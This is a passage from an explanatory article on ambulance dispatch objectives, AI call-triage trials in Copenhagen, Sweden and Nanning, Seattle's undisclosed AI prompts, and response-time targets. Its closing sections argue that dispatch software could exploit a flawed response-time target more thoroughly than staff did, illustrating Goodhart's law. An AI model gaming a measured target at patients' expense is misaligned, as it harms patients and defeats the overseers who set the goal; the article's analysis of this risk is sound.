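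Those differences come from the simplest models, in which every journey takes exactly the predicted time and an ambulance is always free. Erkut and colleagues then allowed journey times to vary and ambulances to be busy. The table shows the predicted number of survivors with six ambulances that are busy 30% of the time.

| Objective | Program ignores both kinds of uncertainty | Program allows for both |
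|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 697 | 745 |
| Coverage | 762 | 809 |
| Survival | 809 | 809 |

When journey times vary, optimizing for coverage does as well as optimizing for survival. An ambulance three minutes away will almost certainly arrive within the threshold, while one expected to take just under nine minutes might well miss it. Expected coverage therefore falls gradually with distance, much as survival does, instead of dropping from 100% to zero at a fixed distance. Across 126 combinations of fleet size and workload, the two objectives tied in 51, survival did better in 43 and coverage did better in 32. Coverage could do better only because the search method does not always find the best sites.

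This seriously weakens the argument that coverage models lead to avoidable deaths, at least when planners use them to place stations. A crude coverage model can result in several percent fewer survivors than the best placement of the same fleet, but a realistic one may result in almost as many. Minimizing the mean response time still did worse, although Erkut and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not have found the sites with the lowest mean.

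The numbers of lives in the table are hypothetical, because the calculation assumes that survival depends on speed in every urgent call as it does in cardiac arrest. In Calgary, whose records Erkut and colleagues also examined, only 17% of top-priority calls were for chest pain, cardiac arrest or other heart problems. The percentage differences between objectives are more useful than the totals, but they too are based on the assumption that speed matters far more than it really does.

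Erkut and colleagues also report that three different survival curves led to the same station sites, and conclude that the exact shape of the curve is not very important. The test is weaker than it sounds because it compared only two shapes, both based on the same study of cardiac arrest. One of the three curves was exactly half the height of another, and halving every patient's chance of survival cannot change which sites are best.

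### Patients who are not in cardiac arrest

A survival objective for a whole ambulance service would need a curve for each condition. Erkut and colleagues suggest adding the curves together, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Knight, Harper and Smith (2012) built a model of this kind. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) lists them among several groups that have maximized survival instead of coverage. But the mortality studies give little basis for most of the curves, so a designer would have to guess them, and those guesses can change who gets an ambulance first.

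Maximizing survival alone can also neglect patients who are in pain. Suppose a woman with a broken hip has a 97% chance of survival whether the ambulance takes ten minutes or two hours. Her survival curve is flat, so sending help sooner adds nothing to the objective, and a dispatch program could leave her waiting to keep the ambulance free for someone else who might call. Most people would think her pain is a good reason to send it. A usable objective needs a penalty for long waits as well as a survival curve, and medical research cannot determine how large the penalty should be.

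A threshold is less demanding, and a well-chosen one may still produce adequate survival. Researchers studying Hanover County, Virginia, placed ambulances to maximize coverage at different thresholds and compared the results with the placement that maximized survival. The placements for seven and eight minutes matched its survival. Eight minutes may have been a reasonable planning figure for that county, but the result depends on where people live and where ambulances can wait, so it does not show that eight minutes is right for London or rural Wales.

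### Fewer late arrivals and longer waits

Deciding where ambulances should wait is different from deciding which one to send. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and Van der Mei (2017) tested a program that makes the second decision with coverage as its objective. Guigues and colleagues set out the rule. For each district that an ambulance could reach within the threshold, the program calculates the coverage that would disappear if the ambulance left:

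λ × (1 − q) × q^(k−1)

Here λ is the number of calls expected from the district, q is the share of time ambulances are busy, and k is the number of free ambulances that could reach the district in time. The program adds up these losses for each ambulance. Among the ambulances that can reach the patient within the threshold, it sends the one with the smallest total.

Suppose ambulances are busy 30% of the time and the threshold is eight minutes. An ambulance two minutes from the patient is the only one covering a district with ten calls a day, so sending it loses 10 × 0.7 = 7 covered calls. Another, seven minutes away, shares another district with ten calls a day with one other ambulance, so sending it loses 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1. The program sends the second ambulance. It does not count the extra five minutes, because both ambulances would arrive within eight minutes. If the patient is in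 cardiac arrest, that delay lowers the chance of survival from 23.1% to 7.5%, according to the Ontario curve.

When no ambulance can arrive in time, the program makes the same calculation for every free ambulance, regardless of how late each would be. It could send one that is 25 minutes away and keep one that is 9 minutes away in reserve, because both responses count equally as failures. English dispatchers had a similar incentive to neglect calls that had already passed eight minutes, but they could see how long the patient had been waiting.

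Guigues and colleagues (2026) report that, in simulations, this rule produced far fewer late arrivals than sending the closest ambulance, but a much longer mean response time. A program can therefore improve its score on a threshold while the average patient waits longer. Hua and Zaman put the reduction in late arrivals at 18%, which would mean, for example, 8.2% of calls late instead of 10%. However, they attribute it to the "optimal policy" in the study by Jagtenberg and colleagues, which may be a different rule.

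One safeguard is to send the closest ambulance to the most urgent calls and let the program weigh future coverage only for the rest. Andersson and Värbrand (2007) and Bandara, Mayorga and McLay (2014) proposed such policies. These policies limit the harm to patients in cardiac arrest, as long as the control room has recognized the arrest.

### What newer programs optimize

Recent programs have moved away from optimizing for a single response-time threshold, though they don't always optimize for survival instead. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, aimed to minimize mean response time. For past days of emergency calls in San Francisco, they worked out with hindsight which ambulance was best for each call and where it should have waited afterwards. They then trained a model to make the same decisions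 using only what a dispatcher would have known at the time, such as how many ambulances were free nearby and where people had recently called from.

The test used two weeks of calls held out from training. Both comparison policies sent the closest free ambulance, but afterward one returned it to a fixed station and the other to the nearest station. With 50 ambulances, about the number the city used, the best models cut the mean response time by up to 19% compared with fixed stations and 28% compared with the nearest station. With 25 ambulances on busy afternoons, the reductions were 7.3% and 2.5%.

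The largest gains came when there was plenty of spare capacity. Crews were busy less than 30% of the time with 50 ambulances, compared with almost 60% with 25 ambulances on busy afternoons. A service short of ambulances should expect something closer to the smaller gains. The simulation also assumed that ambulances set off instantly and travelled in straight lines at 30 kilometres an hour. Real crews need time to set off whichever ambulance is chosen, so the same saving in driving time would be a smaller percentage of the total response time.

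Lin and colleagues worked with Hong Kong's Fire Services Department on the narrower question of when to send a second ambulance to a cardiac arrest in case traffic delays the first. Their program considers a range of plausible traffic conditions and calculates the most time by which a second ambulance, taking another route, could beat the first. If this exceeds a limit set in seconds, the program recommends sending both. The limit is in effect the potential time saving needed to justify making another ambulance unavailable, and a control room can raise it when few are free.

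Researchers replayed 1,160 incidents using Google's live traffic estimates. For each incident, they measured how many seconds later help arrived than with the fastest simulated option.

| Policy | Average delay (seconds) | Average delay in the worst 5% of incidents (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One ambulance from the depot that serves the area | 59.6 | 324.1 |
| One ambulance from the depot with the shortest predicted journey | 5.2 | 79.8 |
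| Second ambulance for about half of the incidents | 2.5 | 43.3 |
| Second ambulance for every incident | 1.0 | 20.5 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing fixed areas with predicted journey times, which saved 54 seconds on average without using any more ambulances. Always sending a second ambulance saved another 4 seconds. On the Ontario curve, cutting 4 seconds from a response of about ten minutes raises the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. The second ambulance was more useful in the worst cases, where it saved about a minute. But the experiment counted the extra ambulances without estimating how much longer other patients would wait for them, so it cannot establish whether sending them would save lives overall.

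The objective that Guigues and colleagues used in their 2026 study is broader. Their program minimizes the cost of the current response, plus a penalty for each patient left in the queue, plus a measure of preparedness, which is the expected cost of stations running out of ambulances. The cost of sending an ambulance is:

θt + M

The weight θ is 4 for high-priority calls and 1 for low-priority ones, and M is a penalty for sending the wrong type of crew. Some evidence from real patients suggests that crew type matters. Guigues and colleagues (2022) cite a comparison of two ambulance systems in which people with witnessed cardiac arrests did better where dispatchers matched basic or advanced ambulances to the emergency than where every ambulance was advanced.

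In simulations based on two years of calls from Rio de Janeiro, the program had a lower average cost than all nine earlier policies in most settings, and its response times were among the shortest. It did less well with very few ambulances, because the preparedness measure assumes that each station mostly handles its own area. Guigues and colleagues conclude that a service with so few ambulances mainly needs more of them.

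For a high-priority call that any crew can handle, the penalty M is zero for a basic ambulance and 1,500 for an advanced one. If times are in seconds, as the size of the penalty suggests, then at the weight of 4 it equals 375 seconds of response time. Other terms being equal, the program would therefore send a basic crew even if an advanced one could arrive six minutes sooner. On the Ontario curve, adding 375 seconds to a 4-minute response would reduce the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest from 15.1% to 3.3%. Guigues and colleagues say that their numerical results are examples and not guidelines for dispatching. A service that adopted the software would have to choose its own weights, and an error of this kind would not show up in the average cost, which is calculated with the same weights.

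### From simulation to control room

No control room is reported to have used any of these newer programs. The San Francisco and Rio results come entirely from simulations, as do those of Hua and Zaman. Hong Kong's Fire Services Department supplied records and advice, but the tests of the second-ambulance rule were also simulated. The city already uses the simpler rule of sending the ambulance with the shortest predicted journey, so it may already have most of the 54-second saving.

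*Hanover County Improves Its Response to Emergency Medical 911 Patients* describes a pilot scheme in which the county replaced some of its ambulances and fire engines with three quick-response sport utility vehicles. The county relied on models that estimated how much the change would improve its main measure, the share of patients reached within nine minutes of dispatch. The researchers then used two years of data to evaluate the scheme.

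In this case, real vehicles moved because of a coverage objective. The clock started at dispatch, so the measure excluded the time spent answering the call and questioning the caller. As with cars in England, a smaller vehicle that couldn't take the patient to hospital could still improve the score, so the nine-minute figure alone could not show whether patients were better off.

### Who gets the slow ambulance

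Erkut and colleagues give an example of two places 18 minutes apart, one with ten times as many emergencies as the other. If the only ambulance waits halfway between them, it can reach everyone in nine minutes, so coverage at nine minutes is 100%. If it waits in the busier place instead, it can reach patients there in two minutes. By the Ontario curve, the expected number of survivors from 11 cardiac arrests then rises from 0.5 to 2.3, but the chance of survival in the quieter place falls from 4.6% to 0.5%.

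Here, maximizing coverage protects the smaller place only because it lies just inside the threshold. If it were a few minutes further away, maximizing coverage would also put the ambulance where most people live. Similarly, the Hanover County study found that thresholds of nine and ten minutes gave more equal outcomes than seven or eight, and better survival in rural areas, presumably because more rural homes were then close enough to count as covered.

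Some objectives are less fair than they look. Andersson and Värbrand's program, for example, is meant to protect the least prepared district. In its simplest form, it scores a district by adding up 1/t for the nearby ambulances and dividing by the expected number of calls, where t is the travel time in minutes. A town with ten calls a day and one ambulance 5 minutes away scores 0.02, while a village with one call a day and an ambulance 40 minutes away scores 0.025, so the program would rate the village as better prepared. Dividing by the number of calls makes sense for deciding where the next ambulance will be most useful, but it does not give people in the village the same protection as people in the town.

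Dispatch can become more efficient and fairer at the same time. In San Francisco, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's program shortened journeys most in the quieter west and south of the city, although its only objective was to reduce the mean journey time. The usual policies had drawn ambulances towards the busiest districts, where an extra one added little. Moving some of them out both helped the quieter areas and lowered the average. Such improvements are most likely where the existing arrangement is poor and there are ambulances to spare.

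When the two do conflict, a service can add a limit to the objective. Hua and Zaman describe a model by McLay and Mayorga (2013) that balances efficiency against equity with four fairness constraints. A simpler version would maximize expected survival while capping every patient's wait. In the example with two patients, a service with a ten-minute limit would have to reject Policy C and choose B, which means 55 fewer survivors among 2,000 patients. With an eight-minute limit, it would choose A and lose another 64.

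Some people would object even to the ten-minute limit. Erkut and colleagues cite the economists' argument that equal access implicitly values lives differently, because a service can spend far more to save one person in a remote area than to save one in a city. A villager could reply that people pay for an ambulance service partly for the assurance that somebody will come, wherever they live. North American services commonly compromise by aiming to reach 90% of calls within 9 minutes in towns, 15 in rural areas and 30 in wilderness. A program can calculate how many fewer people would survive because of each limit, but the people who run and pay for the service should choose between them.

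## AI systems that assess emergency calls

Programs that choose which ambulance to send usually treat the urgency of each call as already known. Researchers and companies have built models that estimate it from the caller's speech, the call-taker's notes or the answers to the scripted questions. Two randomized trials have tested such models on live calls. In one, the model detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did but had no clear effect on dispatchers' own recognition of them. In the other, the model slightly improved dispatchers' choice of which patient to help first. Neither trial was designed to test whether more patients survived.

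### From words to a score

Copenhagen's ambulance service tested a model that takes the audio of the call as its input. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how one program turns the speech into text and a second uses the text to estimate whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model recalculates the probability every second, using everything said so far. If the probability passes a preset limit, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen, with no explanation of what triggered it.

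A Swedish tool works from what nurses record while they question the caller. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,367 inputs. Of these, 1,432 represent common words and word pairs in the nurses' notes, and 861 represent particular answers to particular questions. The rest cover the type of call, the patient's age and sex, the location and the time. The tool combines them by gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

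The result is four probabilities, which the tool combines into one score using fixed weights. The table applies those weights to two invented patients.

| Predicted outcome | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's first examination finds something abnormal | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Crew gives treatment or alerts the hospital | 1 | 50% | 80% |
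| Hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days | 1 | 40% | 80% |
| Weighted average | | 33.8% | 32.5% |

Patient A is slightly ahead and would get the next ambulance. Somebody has to choose the weights, as in a dispatch program. If all four outcomes were weighted equally, Patient B would be well ahead, 47.5% to 35%.

The effect of a score also depends on what the control room does with it. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who accepted an alert had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. In Sweden, the score helped determine which of several waiting patients got the next ambulance. In Seattle, a similar model suggests which callers should talk to a nurse instead of getting an ambulance straight away.

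### What the model learns to predict

Designers train a model on past calls, each paired with a label, which is the answer the model should give. The easiest label to obtain is the category that staff gave the call, because every call has one. But a model trained on these categories also learns the habits staff had in assigning them, including any they developed to meet a target.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town and 1,000 in distant villages call about similar chest pain, and 100 in each group are having a heart attack. Staff put 80% of the town calls in the top category but only 50% of the village calls, because they doubt an ambulance could reach the villages in time. The table shows what a model that knows the caller's location would learn from each of three labels.

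| Label | Town callers | Village callers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff put the call in the top category | 80% | 50% |
| Patient had a heart attack, complete records | 10% | 10% |
| Patient had a heart attack, records that miss 30 village cases | 10% | 7% |

A model trained on the first label would rate village callers as less urgent than other callers who are just as ill. Testing it on more past calls would not reveal the problem if the test used the same categories, because a model that copied the staff's habit would score higher than one that did not. Deleting the location might not help much either, since the notes could still mention farms and village names.

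The second label avoids this, but real hospital records are closer to the third. Some patients die before they reach hospital, and others go to a hospital whose records the researchers cannot link to the call. The Swedish trial accepted only patients with a valid national identification number, which would exclude many visitors. At the second of its two sites, the researchers could not collect comprehensive hospital outcomes. Ambulance crews also did not record particular vital signs for 11% to 14% of patients, though emergency department records filled most of those gaps.

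Deaths are less open to interpretation than categories, but they are a poor label for conditions that crews treat well. If nearly everyone with a severe allergic reaction survives because an ambulance arrives quickly with adrenaline, a model trained only to predict deaths could rank those calls as low-risk. Other labels that look like outcomes depend partly on staff decisions. Crews judge whether to drive to hospital with sirens, and admission can depend on whether a bed is free.

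The Swedish group has changed its labels over time. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) used hospital admission, critical care and death within two days, and compared the resulting scores with the priorities that dispatchers had assigned. The tool in the later trial gives half its weight to what the crew finds on arrival. This is closer to the patient's condition at the time of the call than the earlier labels are, but after an hour's wait the patient may be much sicker than when they spoke to the nurse.

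Researchers in Nanning, China, also used findings from the scene. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers patients with symptoms such as chest pain or breathlessness. The researchers counted a case as critical if the ambulance doctor recorded a death, a rapid decline or dangerous vital signs that treatment had not corrected. Their model checks the call-taker's notes for 300 common pairs of Chinese characters. They trained it on 28,332 cases from 2021 to 2024 and tested it on 10,191 from 2025.

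A model using age, sex and other basic information ranked a randomly chosen critical patient above a randomly chosen non-critical patient 68% of the time. Adding the notes raised this to 81%. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, 78% were critical, compared with 24% of all patients in the test.

The numbers for the Nanning model imply that 35% of the cases used to train it were critical, compared with 24% in 2025. Perhaps people had started calling about milder problems, or doctors had started recording cases differently. A model can still rank patients well after such a change but overstate the risk to all of them, which matters if a control room sends an ambulance whenever the score passes a fixed limit. The Nanning model has been tested only on old records, so its effect on dispatchers is unknown.

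### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest trial

Work in Copenhagen also began with good results on past calls. In a study published in 2019, Blomberg and colleagues found that an AI model flagged 84.1% of real cardiac arrests (its sensitivity) and correctly left 97.3% of other calls unflagged (its specificity).

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019, and the model processed 169,049 calls. When the model flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest, a computer determined at random whether the dispatcher was shown an alert. The main comparison covers 654 flagged calls that the Danish registry later confirmed as cardiac arrests.

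| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started giving instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Patient's heartbeat returned | 31.8% | 28.9% |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Yet the model itself flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the group that saw the alerts, the model was also about 20 seconds faster than the dispatchers on average.

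The trial had little chance of showing a large benefit. It compared only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but an improvement that large would have taken recognition above 100%. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit. Even so, dispatchers who saw alerts failed to recognise 22 arrests. The researchers later thought they should have trained the dispatchers more, but the dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because most of them were wrong.

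### Why most alerts are false

Cardiac arrests are rare, so even an accurate model can raise more false alarms than true ones. If 100 of 10,000 calls are about cardiac arrests, a model with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% would raise 85 true alarms and 297 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Other calls | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
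| Total | 382 | 9,618 | 10,000 |

The model detects 85 of the 100 cardiac arrests, but only 22% of its 382 alerts are correct. The other 297 alerts are false alarms, which come from 3% of the 9,900 calls that don't involve a cardiac arrest. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct alerts to only 25%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms to 99 and increase the share of correct alerts to 46%.

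In Copenhagen, cardiac arrests were rarer than in this example, at about 66 in every 10,000 calls, and specificity was slightly higher, at 97.4%. The system's alerts were correct 17.8% of the time, while dispatchers who suspected an arrest were correct 55.8% of the time.

A false alarm, like sending several ambulances to one patient, can leave the next caller waiting for a crew from further away. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more patients who were not in cardiac arrest. That is about 28 unnecessary emergency responses for each additional arrest recognised. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have increased by 2.7%.

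Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many of the 54 patients would have survived because somebody recognised the arrest, and on how much longer the remaining callers would have waited. The trial did not measure either. If recognition raised the patients' chance of survival by 5 percentage points, which is only a guess, two or three more of them would have survived.

A rough calculation suggests that the average delay would be small in a large city. In Copenhagen, about 35% of the false alarms would have changed the response, so the 297 in the example would lead to roughly 105 unnecessary emergency responses. If each occupied an ambulance for an hour, the service would lose 105 ambulance-hours for every 10,000 calls. Copenhagen gets that many calls in about four weeks, so it would lose just under four ambulance-hours a day across the whole fleet. A rural service with two ambulances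 would have fewer false alarms, but each would occupy half of its fleet.

### The Swedish trial

Spangler and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using their tool only to choose between patients already waiting for an ambulance. A wrong recommendation could send the ambulance to the less ill patient first, but it did not send an extra ambulance.

The trial took place at two control rooms in central Sweden between February 2021 and December 2024. It covered adults whom a nurse had put in a low-priority category. When an ambulance became free and at least two of these patients were waiting, the dispatcher could ask the computer to compare them. The computer then randomly either showed or withheld which patient had the highest risk score. Either way, the dispatcher talked to the nurses and made the final choice. The analysis includes 1,245 of these decisions, involving 2,764 patients.

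The researchers judged the decisions using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure. The scores were based mainly on what the crew measured on arrival. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one tied for the highest.

Dispatchers who saw the tool's recommendation were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who did not. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers on their own did only a little better than chance. With the recommendation, their advantage over chance nearly doubled.

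The statistical evidence for this improvement is weak, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could determine whether the result was statistically significant. They had planned to include 1,500 decisions but stopped early so the study could go into a doctoral thesis.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the recommendation, and 54.0% when they could not. The researchers later estimated that always following it would have raised the share of correct decisions to 72.2%. The screen also showed the model's confidence level. The model's choice was right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases. Relying more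 on their own judgement when confidence was low might have helped, though the researchers estimated that a combination of this kind would do no better than always following the model.

Some dispatchers seem to have bypassed the trial's rules to see the tool's advice. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because dispatchers entered the same patients into another comparison before sending an ambulance. In 200 of these, the computer had hidden the recommendation, which suggests that dispatchers tried again in the hope of seeing it. This is a weakness in the trial, although the patients in the two groups were similar in age, sex and waiting time.

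NEWS was a good choice of measure for the trial because it was not one of the four outcomes the model learned to predict. Spangler and colleagues explain the choice with the orthogonality thesis, an idea from AI safety that a system's ability is independent of its goals. A model can predict its labels very well even if those labels are a poor guide to who needs an ambulance, so a fair test needs a separate measure.

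The separation is incomplete, however, because the researchers chose the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the combined score behave like NEWS. This gives the tool some advantage when NEWS is the test. The model favoured patients with fever, infection or breathing difficulties more often than dispatchers did, and those problems tend to raise NEWS directly. A patient with a stroke or a broken hip can have nearly normal vital signs and still need help soon.

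The trial also could not establish that patients were better off. The median wait before an ambulance set off was 45 minutes in both groups. For the patient who got an ambulance first, the median was 29 minutes with the tool's recommendation and 32 without, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The tool mainly changed who waited, which is expected because it added no ambulances. Nobody identified a safety problem during the trial, but it included only patients whom a nurse had already judged less urgent.

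### How Seattle came to use AI on live calls

Seattle has used a model for more than two years to help decide which callers should not get an ambulance straight away. It comes from Corti, the Danish company behind the model that Copenhagen tested. The Seattle Times revealed in June 2026 that the city had not told callers about the model (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*).

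Seattle's Fire Department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019. At first, it used Corti's AI only to check completed calls, for example to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. According to Corti's *Seattle Fire Dept Triaging Accuracy*, the department could reliably review 0.25% of its calls before then, which would be about 370 of its 149,000 emergency medical calls a year. There is a strong case for using software to check far more calls.

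When the Seattle Fire Department launched its nurse line as a separate project, Fire Chief Harold Scoggins expected dispatchers to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). Callers speak to nurses in Texas who work for the parent company of American Medical Response (AMR), the city's private ambulance contractor. A nurse can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic or order an AMR ambulance.

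In the same year, the department changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet the city's time standards. The city also stopped tracking how long they took. This affected many people who needed transport, since most callers transferred to the nurse line still went to hospital by ambulance (Beekman, *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*).

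The department combined the two projects in December 2023, when it began using Corti's AI during live calls. The software analyses every medical call and displays a message if it identifies the caller as suitable for the nurse line. The department says dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring the message.

Corti announced in 2024 that transfers to the nurse line had risen by 50%, and quoted Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, crediting its technology. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. Neither figure shows that triage improved, because transfers would rise whether the extra callers had minor rashes or early signs of a serious infection. Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent in how often they used the nurse line, but said in 2025 that this had not happened. Sayre, who also co-authored the Copenhagen trial,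 still said the work had validated the system and proposed using it for more serious calls.

The Copenhagen results are not good evidence for Seattle's prompts, because they measure how well a model detects cardiac arrests, whereas the prompts are meant to identify people who can safely wait. A wrong prompt could also leave a seriously ill person without an ambulance, while a false alarm in Copenhagen could send an unnecessary one. When Beekman asked in May 2026, the department had no figures on whether the prompts had helped or harmed callers.

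### What Seattle did not disclose

Corti had advertised its work in Seattle for years, and The Urbanist, a local news site, included the company in an account of the city's AI pilots. But the site described the tool as analysing "non-emergency calls", so residents would not have learned from it that software was analysing their emergency calls. The department confirmed that it had neither informed callers nor held a public review.

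The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that in 2019 a city technology officer warned the Fire Department about bias and advised it to plan how to share details with the public, but that little came of this. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), the warning mentioned accents, disabilities and race.

Accents are a particular concern for a model that works from speech, because a transcription error can change the score. The Swedish and Nanning researchers checked their tools for differences by age and sex, but not for callers with strong accents or speech impairments. Nobody has published results of such a check for Seattle.

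The city has been more open about another Corti product. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of software that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the software before using it, and patients can refuse. The assessment does not cover the prompts during emergency calls.

### What the software did and did not decide

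The software could suggest the nurse line, but it did not send or refuse ambulances. A dispatcher decided whether to transfer the caller, a nurse decided what the caller needed, and AMR decided when its ambulance would go. City officials had agreed to exempt those ambulances from time standards.

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old woman, waited more than ten hours in 2022 for an ambulance ordered through the nurse line and was later found dead at home. Her estate sued the city and AMR, which both denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when Hogan died and whether the wait caused her death. AMR settled in the summer of 2026. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, links the software to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. If that lawsuit is the Hogan case, the link is wrong, because the live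 prompts did not begin until December 2023.

The prompts could affect patients even though a human made every decision. In Sweden, showing a recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it from 54% to 81%. The Copenhagen alerts had little effect, so we cannot assume that Seattle's dispatchers follow their prompts as often. But if the prompts caused even part of the 32% rise in transfers, they moved some callers from a system with time limits to one without. Those callers' waits also disappeared from the city's records, much as late calls disappear from a contractor's results when a local authority exempts them.

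At a council hearing in September 2026, Scoggins defended the nurse line as a response to rising demand and told councillors that the dispatcher was still in control. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) quotes one councillor, Rob Saka, insisting that humans be involved throughout. Another, Bob Kettle, was more concerned about the waits. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that Kettle pointed out the city could not know whether Hogan's experience was unusual. Scoggins replied that AMR was responsible for tracking those calls because they were "now out of our system".

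Kettle wants the city to track the waits and consider setting time standards for them. Some other cities already do this, and some automatically raise a patient's priority if the ambulance is late. Seattle signed a new five-year contract with AMR in 2025, so it would need AMR's agreement to make the change before the contract ends. Officials told the hearing that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program, but did not immediately give details. In November, after the 2019 warning became public, experts called on the city to suspend the program until it had completed a public evaluation.

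## Does automation make the distortion worse?

In Seattle, the software's prompts may have led dispatchers to put more callers under a rule that city officials had made. Automation could worsen the effects of a response-time target in a similar way, by applying a flawed rule more widely and consistently than staff did. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The target departs from patient benefit.
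2. The software controls something that can improve the measured result without helping patients.
3. The software exploits this gap more thoroughly than staff did.
4. Nobody notices the problem and corrects it.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. There is good evidence that targets depart from patient benefit, and gaming in England continued for years after inspectors noticed it. Whether the other two premises are true depends mostly on what a control room allows the software to do.

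### Rewarding what is easy to measure

An eight-minute threshold is a poor guide to benefit, because survival after a cardiac arrest falls gradually with delay and most urgent calls are not cardiac arrests. According to Bevan and Hamblin, English inspectors found a common view that saving a patient after "8.01 minutes" counted as a failure. But the choice of objective sometimes makes little difference to survival. Once the Edmonton model allowed for variable journey times, optimizing for coverage saved about as many simulated patients as optimizing for survival.

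A target for speed also leaves out everything else an ambulance service does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show why that matters when one person has several tasks. In a version with two tasks, the employer pays:

w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each unit of those results, and β is a fixed wage. If the worker's effort is limited, raising α₁ draws attention away from the second task. The employer could compensate by raising α₂, but only if the second task can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the reward for the measurable task should be weaker when the competing tasks are harder to measure, and that a fixed wage alone is sometimes the best contract.

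Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and good writing. In an ambulance service, response time is easy to measure and the quality of training is not, so the theory predicts that training will suffer. A training manager told Wankhade that training was among the first things to go.

Weakening the reward works for people because they have other reasons to do a good job. In the model, a worker who already shares the employer's goal needs no incentive. A dispatch program has no such motives. If its objective gives no weight to pain, a patient's pain won't affect its decisions, even if the weight on speed is small.

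Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are more useful here. An employer can restrict what a worker may do instead of rewarding the right choice. Similarly, a control room can require its program to send the closest ambulance to every recognised cardiac arrest. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. This suggests that an ambulance service should not let any person or program judged on response times decide how urgent a call is.

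### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can stop tracking the goal. The ambulance cases in the table are illustrations.

| Form | Why the proxy fails | Ambulance case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also favours errors that flatter the score | The shortest predicted journey tends to be one that the computer has underestimated |
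| Extremal | A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values | A service reaches 99% of urgent calls in time by holding most of its ambulances back from everyone else |
| Causal | The people using the measure change it without changing what matters | The government starts the clock two minutes later, and responses look faster |
| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the measure | Staff change 8:20 to 7:55 after the ambulance has left |

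Only the adversarial form requires anyone to want to beat the measure. A program could produce the regressional form just by choosing from a long list. Suppose several free ambulances are all 8 minutes away, and the program's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of one minute. If the program picks the shorter of two predictions, that prediction will average about 7.4 minutes. With ten ambulances, the shortest prediction will average about 6.5 minutes, although the journey still takes 8. The patient is no worse off, but control room staff expect help sooner than it will come.

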